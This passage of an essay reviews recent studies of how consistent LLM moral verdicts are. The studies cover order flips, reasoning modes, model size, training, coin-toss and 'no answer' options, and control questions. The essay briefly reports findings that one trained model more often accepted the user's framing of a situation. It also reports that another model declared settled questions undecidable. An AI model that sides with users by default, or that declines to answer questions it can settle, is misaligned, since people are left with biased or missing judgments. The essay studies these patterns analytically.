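There is less evidence on newer models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, the newest of which date from early 2026. The 100 scenarios included ten pairs with the same question in different words. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs, with reasoning on or off.

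Madur, an independent researcher, expected more flips and treats the result as a sign that newer models are more robust. Ten pairs are too few to establish this. A model with a 20% chance of flipping on each pair would still give matching answers on at least nine of the ten about 38% of the time. The models flipped in 6 of 100 comparisons, which is not much lower than the 7.5% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for surface edits. Madur wrote the scenarios himself and based many on well-known examples, so the models may have learned standard answers to some of them in training.

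Turning on reasoning changed 1% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The ethical theory given as the basis for the verdict changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. The justification can therefore change even when the verdict doesn't, and the engineers would miss such changes if they recorded only their AI's yes or no.

Each model also agreed with itself more than with the other models. No model changed its verdict on more than 7 of the 100 scenarios when Madur repeated the identical question. But the five models disagreed with each other on 21 scenarios, including pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley and torturing someone to find a bomb. On these, only about half of the pairs of models agreed. If such questions have determinate answers, some of the models are consistently wrong about them, and rewording the questions may never reveal the error.

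## Tests that try to remove the instability

The engineers in the 20-run example could improve their AI and ask again. If errors caused the changing answers, a better AI should change its answer less often. If the question has no determinate answer, even a very good AI limited to yes or no has nothing to base its choice on, so its answers should keep changing. Once the engineers let it answer "indeterminate", it should give that answer every time, as the invariance argument requires.

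These predictions can fail. In the threshold model, if the policy's true score is one standard deviation from the line, halving the AI's errors cuts the chance that two runs disagree from 27% to 4%. If the score is a tenth of a standard deviation from the line, the chance falls only from 50% to 49%. So flips that survive an improvement may come from a close call that still has a determinate answer.

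Flips on an indeterminate question can also disappear if the improved AI breaks ties in a fixed way. An AI that is allowed to answer "indeterminate" might ignore the option or choose it for every question it finds hard.

A forced choice may also leave out the best answer. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave people dilemmas with two possible responses in one experiment and four in another. The added responses were a compromise and one that reframed the problem. Someone who would always choose the compromise might waver between the original two, even though the dilemma has a clear answer for them.

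### Larger models

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two models from the same family as judges of arguments. The larger has about 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the smaller has 8 billion. In the table, a near-tie is a pair of arguments that human raters scored almost equally. The last two columns cover only pairs for which the model chose the same winner in both orders.

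| Model | Flips on near-ties | Flips on pairs with a strong favourite | Agreement with raters on near-ties | Agreement on pairs with a strong favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 35.1% | 22.7% | 55.0% | 93.3% |
| Larger | 16.6% | 2.6% | 57.1% | 95.0% |

The easy pairs, those with a strong favourite, serve as control questions, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues attribute the smaller model's flips on them to limited capacity. The larger model made few such flips, but its flip rate was 14 percentage points higher on near-ties than on easy pairs, compared with a 12-point difference for the smaller model. Greater size therefore removed most of the flips on easy pairs but did not reduce the extra flips on near-ties.

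The model's weakness may have contributed to those 14 points of extra flips, along with the questions themselves, because even a slight order bias can decide a near-tie. Raters' scores can also be nearly tied because the two arguments are equally good, because one is slightly better, or because the raters disagree about what makes an argument good. The larger model could flip in any of these cases, but only some of them are plausible examples of indeterminacy.

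The larger model was also steady on most near-ties, where neither argument was clearly better. It chose the same winner in both orders more than four times out of five, but its choice matched the raters' favourite only 57.1% of the time. Some of those mismatches may not be mistakes, since a tiny difference in the raters' scores could be due to chance.

Size also helped in a study of moral dilemmas. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas from MoralChoice, a collection of short moral scenarios, and let models answer only yes or no. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering on the road. The first version asks whether the driver should tell a friend to put the deer down. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers no to both leaves the deer alive in the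 first version and lets it die in the second.

This double "no" was less common in the larger models of all three families tested. The rate fell from 49.1% to 11.0% for Llama, from 55.0% to 29.8% for Gemma and from 27.4% to 16.5% for Qwen. We would expect this if much of the inconsistency came from error, though developers may also have trained the larger models differently.

A double no is not always an error. Someone might hold that people should not interfere without a strong reason, and that neither outcome provides one. A double no could also be a tie-break in favour of doing nothing. That would fit the fact that the tested models gave a double no on about 30% of the 218 selected dilemmas and on about 12% of the ones left out. To select the dilemmas, Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as a supporter of each of five ethical theories, and kept those in which at least two supporters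 consistently favoured opposite outcomes. But errors could also explain the higher rate, because hard questions produce more of them. The dilemmas left out were not clear control questions either, because all the dilemmas came from the part of MoralChoice that its creators considered highly ambiguous.

Asking the models to think more had mixed effects. On average, they gave fewer double no's when they reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle first, and more when they had to argue against their first answer or imagine the reversed version of the dilemma. The first two prompts also produced more double yeses, which are just as inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double no's, at 6.3%, but gave a double yes in 22.7% of dilemmas. It was therefore inconsistent in 29% of them, compared with about 16% for the larger Llama model. Counting only double no's would have made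 Gemini look like the most stable model. Longer reasoning had also done little to steady verdicts on the Reddit disputes.

### Training that makes answers steadier

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained the smaller model to argue better. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of a given ethical theory. It then compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, and the training rewarded the ones it judged best.

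After training, the model was much steadier on new dilemmas. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios changed 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3% before training.

Its judgment did not improve to match. It still sided with both narrators of a quarrel almost as often as before, and it became slightly worse at choosing the moral of a fable from five options. Its accuracy on the fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, a small drop but unlikely to be chance. The fable task partly tests reading, so this is only weak evidence that the model's moral judgment got worse. But it shows that a model can become steadier on one moral task without becoming more accurate on another.

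De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the most readily available premise, which is usually the user's. The trained model did accept the user's description of a situation more often. The rate rose from 5.2% to 7.5% by its own scoring, and from 54.3% to 58.6% by the larger model's. These two sets of rates are so far apart that only the direction of the change is informative.

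A steady verdict may therefore be wrong. For example, a model that always finds the narrator blameless will give the same verdict regardless of option order, and will be wrong whenever the narrator is at fault.

A steady verdict doesn't show that the question has an answer either. Training the model on old novels cut its order flips from 14.3% to 6.6%, but the scenarios stayed the same, so the flip rate doesn't measure how many of them lack an answer. The drop could mean that training removed errors on questions with determinate answers, or that the model learned a fixed way of settling open questions.

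The training made the model's verdicts steadier but its judgments of paired arguments less steady, even though it had judged such pairs throughout training. It changed its preference when the order changed in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. On pairs that it settled both before and after training, it agreed with human raters about as often as before (82%). The researchers trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once, but two variants of the training also made verdicts steadier without making the model less likely to side with both narrators.

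### Offering a coin toss

If training can make an AI's verdicts steady while hiding that the question is still open, engineers might do better to give the AI an option besides choosing one side. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models from 2024 and 2025, which had to decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The study used 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study with human participants and described each patient by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The patients differed in one respect in nine of the pairs and in several respects in the other five. Each model went through the whole set 60 times.

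Under forced choice, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of answers from the models in that comparison. The human figure combines the answers of many people, who may each have had a firm view, so it does not show that people were less sure than the models. Dickerson and colleagues reply that an organisation using a single model would get all its answers from that model, so the lack of variety matters in practice.

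The researchers then added a third option, "Flip a coin". People used it across the scenarios, while the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing it with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

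None of these options means that the question has no determinate answer. Someone might choose the coin because they think a lottery is determinately the fairest way to treat two people with equal claims, because the case is a close call, or because they don't want to be responsible for a death.

The models tended to avoid tossing a coin, but their choices were not always robust. When the researchers described the second patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of the pairs. Shuffling the order of the questions changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference in 43%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences stayed the same after every such change.

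Almost all of these reversals involved patients with different numbers of dependents. When the researchers removed the record of earlier questions, three models began choosing the coin consistently for one or two pairs, but the patients in those pairs differed only in how much they drank. These models, at least, did not use the coin for the choices that were easiest to reverse, where we would expect it if they were using it to mark open questions.

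A model can also choose the coin toss often because it is malfunctioning. When Dickerson and colleagues made the models' word choice much more random, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 chose the coin almost every time, but they produced a lot of gibberish too.

Training models on human decisions made them choose a coin toss more often, but usually not in the cases where people had chosen it. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. Before training, none of the four ever chose the coin. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had chosen a patient. The models also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin.

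Some of this mismatch was unavoidable because the models were given the patients' descriptions but not told who was deciding. They could not learn that one person tosses a coin over a small age difference and another never does. Simple statistical models fitted to one person's earlier choices correctly predicted 71% to 76% of that person's later choices, compared with 56% to 66% for the trained language models. The two tests split the data differently, but the gap suggests that people vary in when they find a case undecidable. An AI trained on everyone's coin tosses together would not learn which questions are open for everyone.

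### Options for "no answer", with and without control questions

Other models abstain much more readily. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when they compared two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and when they faced 3,000 dilemmas. The models chose one of these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of the value comparisons. On the dilemmas, some Mistral models were neutral in nearly every case, while Llama models mostly picked a side.

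Since all the models received the same dilemmas, these differences must come largely from the models. A model that answers "Depends" to nearly everything has not identified which questions lack an answer. "Depends" may also mean only that the description leaves out relevant facts. Mahajan and colleagues treat neutral answers as a sign of indeterminate preferences, but they do not compare them with answers to control questions for which a neutral answer would be a mistake.

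Instructions also affect how often models abstain. In the study of paired arguments, the two models rarely declared a tie (the larger did so in 0.4% of pairs), but the prompt told them to prefer a winner if there was any meaningful difference and to reserve "tie" for genuine parity. So the low rate of ties is weak evidence that the models cannot recognise one.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, used matched control questions about preferences rather than morality. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an incomplete list of someone's preferences and asked questions that the list either settled or left open. For example, if someone prefers apples to pears and pears to plums, it follows that they prefer apples to plums, but nothing follows about cherries. The models did far worse on the open questions,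 and in several settings they almost never recognised that the question had no answer.

The models often filled the gap with an unstated assumption. When they had to compare two bundles of goods that the list did not rank, they nearly always chose the one containing the best single item, even if that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. This assumption made their answers steady, contrary to the prediction that open questions keep producing flips. An AI asked about the policy might similarly assume that lives always outweigh liberty and answer yes 20 times out of 20.

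Offering the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks. On one of them, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at recognizing open questions but led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose the option even on control questions that the list settled. Without those controls, both models would have appeared to improve.

An incomplete list is a case of ignorance, since the person may well have a preference about cherries. Hosseini and colleagues also set problems with no solution, which are closer to the idea that our moral intuitions cannot all be satisfied together. One was to pair people off so that no two people from different pairs would be at least as happy with each other as with their assigned partners. With some sets of preferences, no such pairing exists. Allowing the models to say that a problem had no solution improved their detection of impossible problems, but they also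 began to call solvable ones impossible.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) applies matched controls to moral decisions. It puts a model in charge of a task in which two actions are defensible, then adds information that leads everyone affected, and whoever is in authority, to favour one of them. This gives the question a clear answer while leaving most of the story unchanged. But the model has to make a binary decision, so the design cannot show whether it would recognise the original version as open.

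De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues come closest to combining both features for moral questions. Besides the ambiguous scenarios, they used 587 clear ones on which people agree, and counted how often the smaller model called a scenario ambiguous or irresolvable. They also put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, either chosen to encourage consistency or picked at random.

| Version of the smaller model | Order flips, ambiguous scenarios | Order flips, clear scenarios | Recognised as ambiguous, ambiguous scenarios | Called irresolvable, clear scenarios |
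|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 1.2% | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| After training | 6.6% | 0.7% | 19.1% | 0.5% |
| Four chosen examples | 2.1% | 0.9% | 22.1% | 5.5% |
| Four random examples | 4.3% | 4.4% | 30.3% | 17.5% |

With the random examples, the model flipped less on the ambiguous scenarios and recognised ambiguity almost twice as often. But it now flipped as often on the clear scenarios as on the ambiguous ones, and it called more than one in six of the clear scenarios irresolvable, so the results on the ambiguous scenarios do not mean the examples worked.

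If the last two columns count the same kind of answer, the untrained model gave it about 19 times as often to ambiguous scenarios as to clear ones. With random examples, the ratio was only 1.7. If the engineers start with a 0.3 probability that a scenario is ambiguous, an "irresolvable" from the untrained model would raise it to about 0.89, while the same answer after random examples would raise it only to about 0.43.

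Even the 0.89 is only the probability that the scenario belongs to MoralChoice's ambiguous group, which may include close calls as well as questions with no answer. To tell these apart, the engineers would need controls that are hard but have a known answer, such as the questions with a stipulated rule and two nearly equal totals. If the AI called those irresolvable too, its answers would show only which questions were difficult for it.
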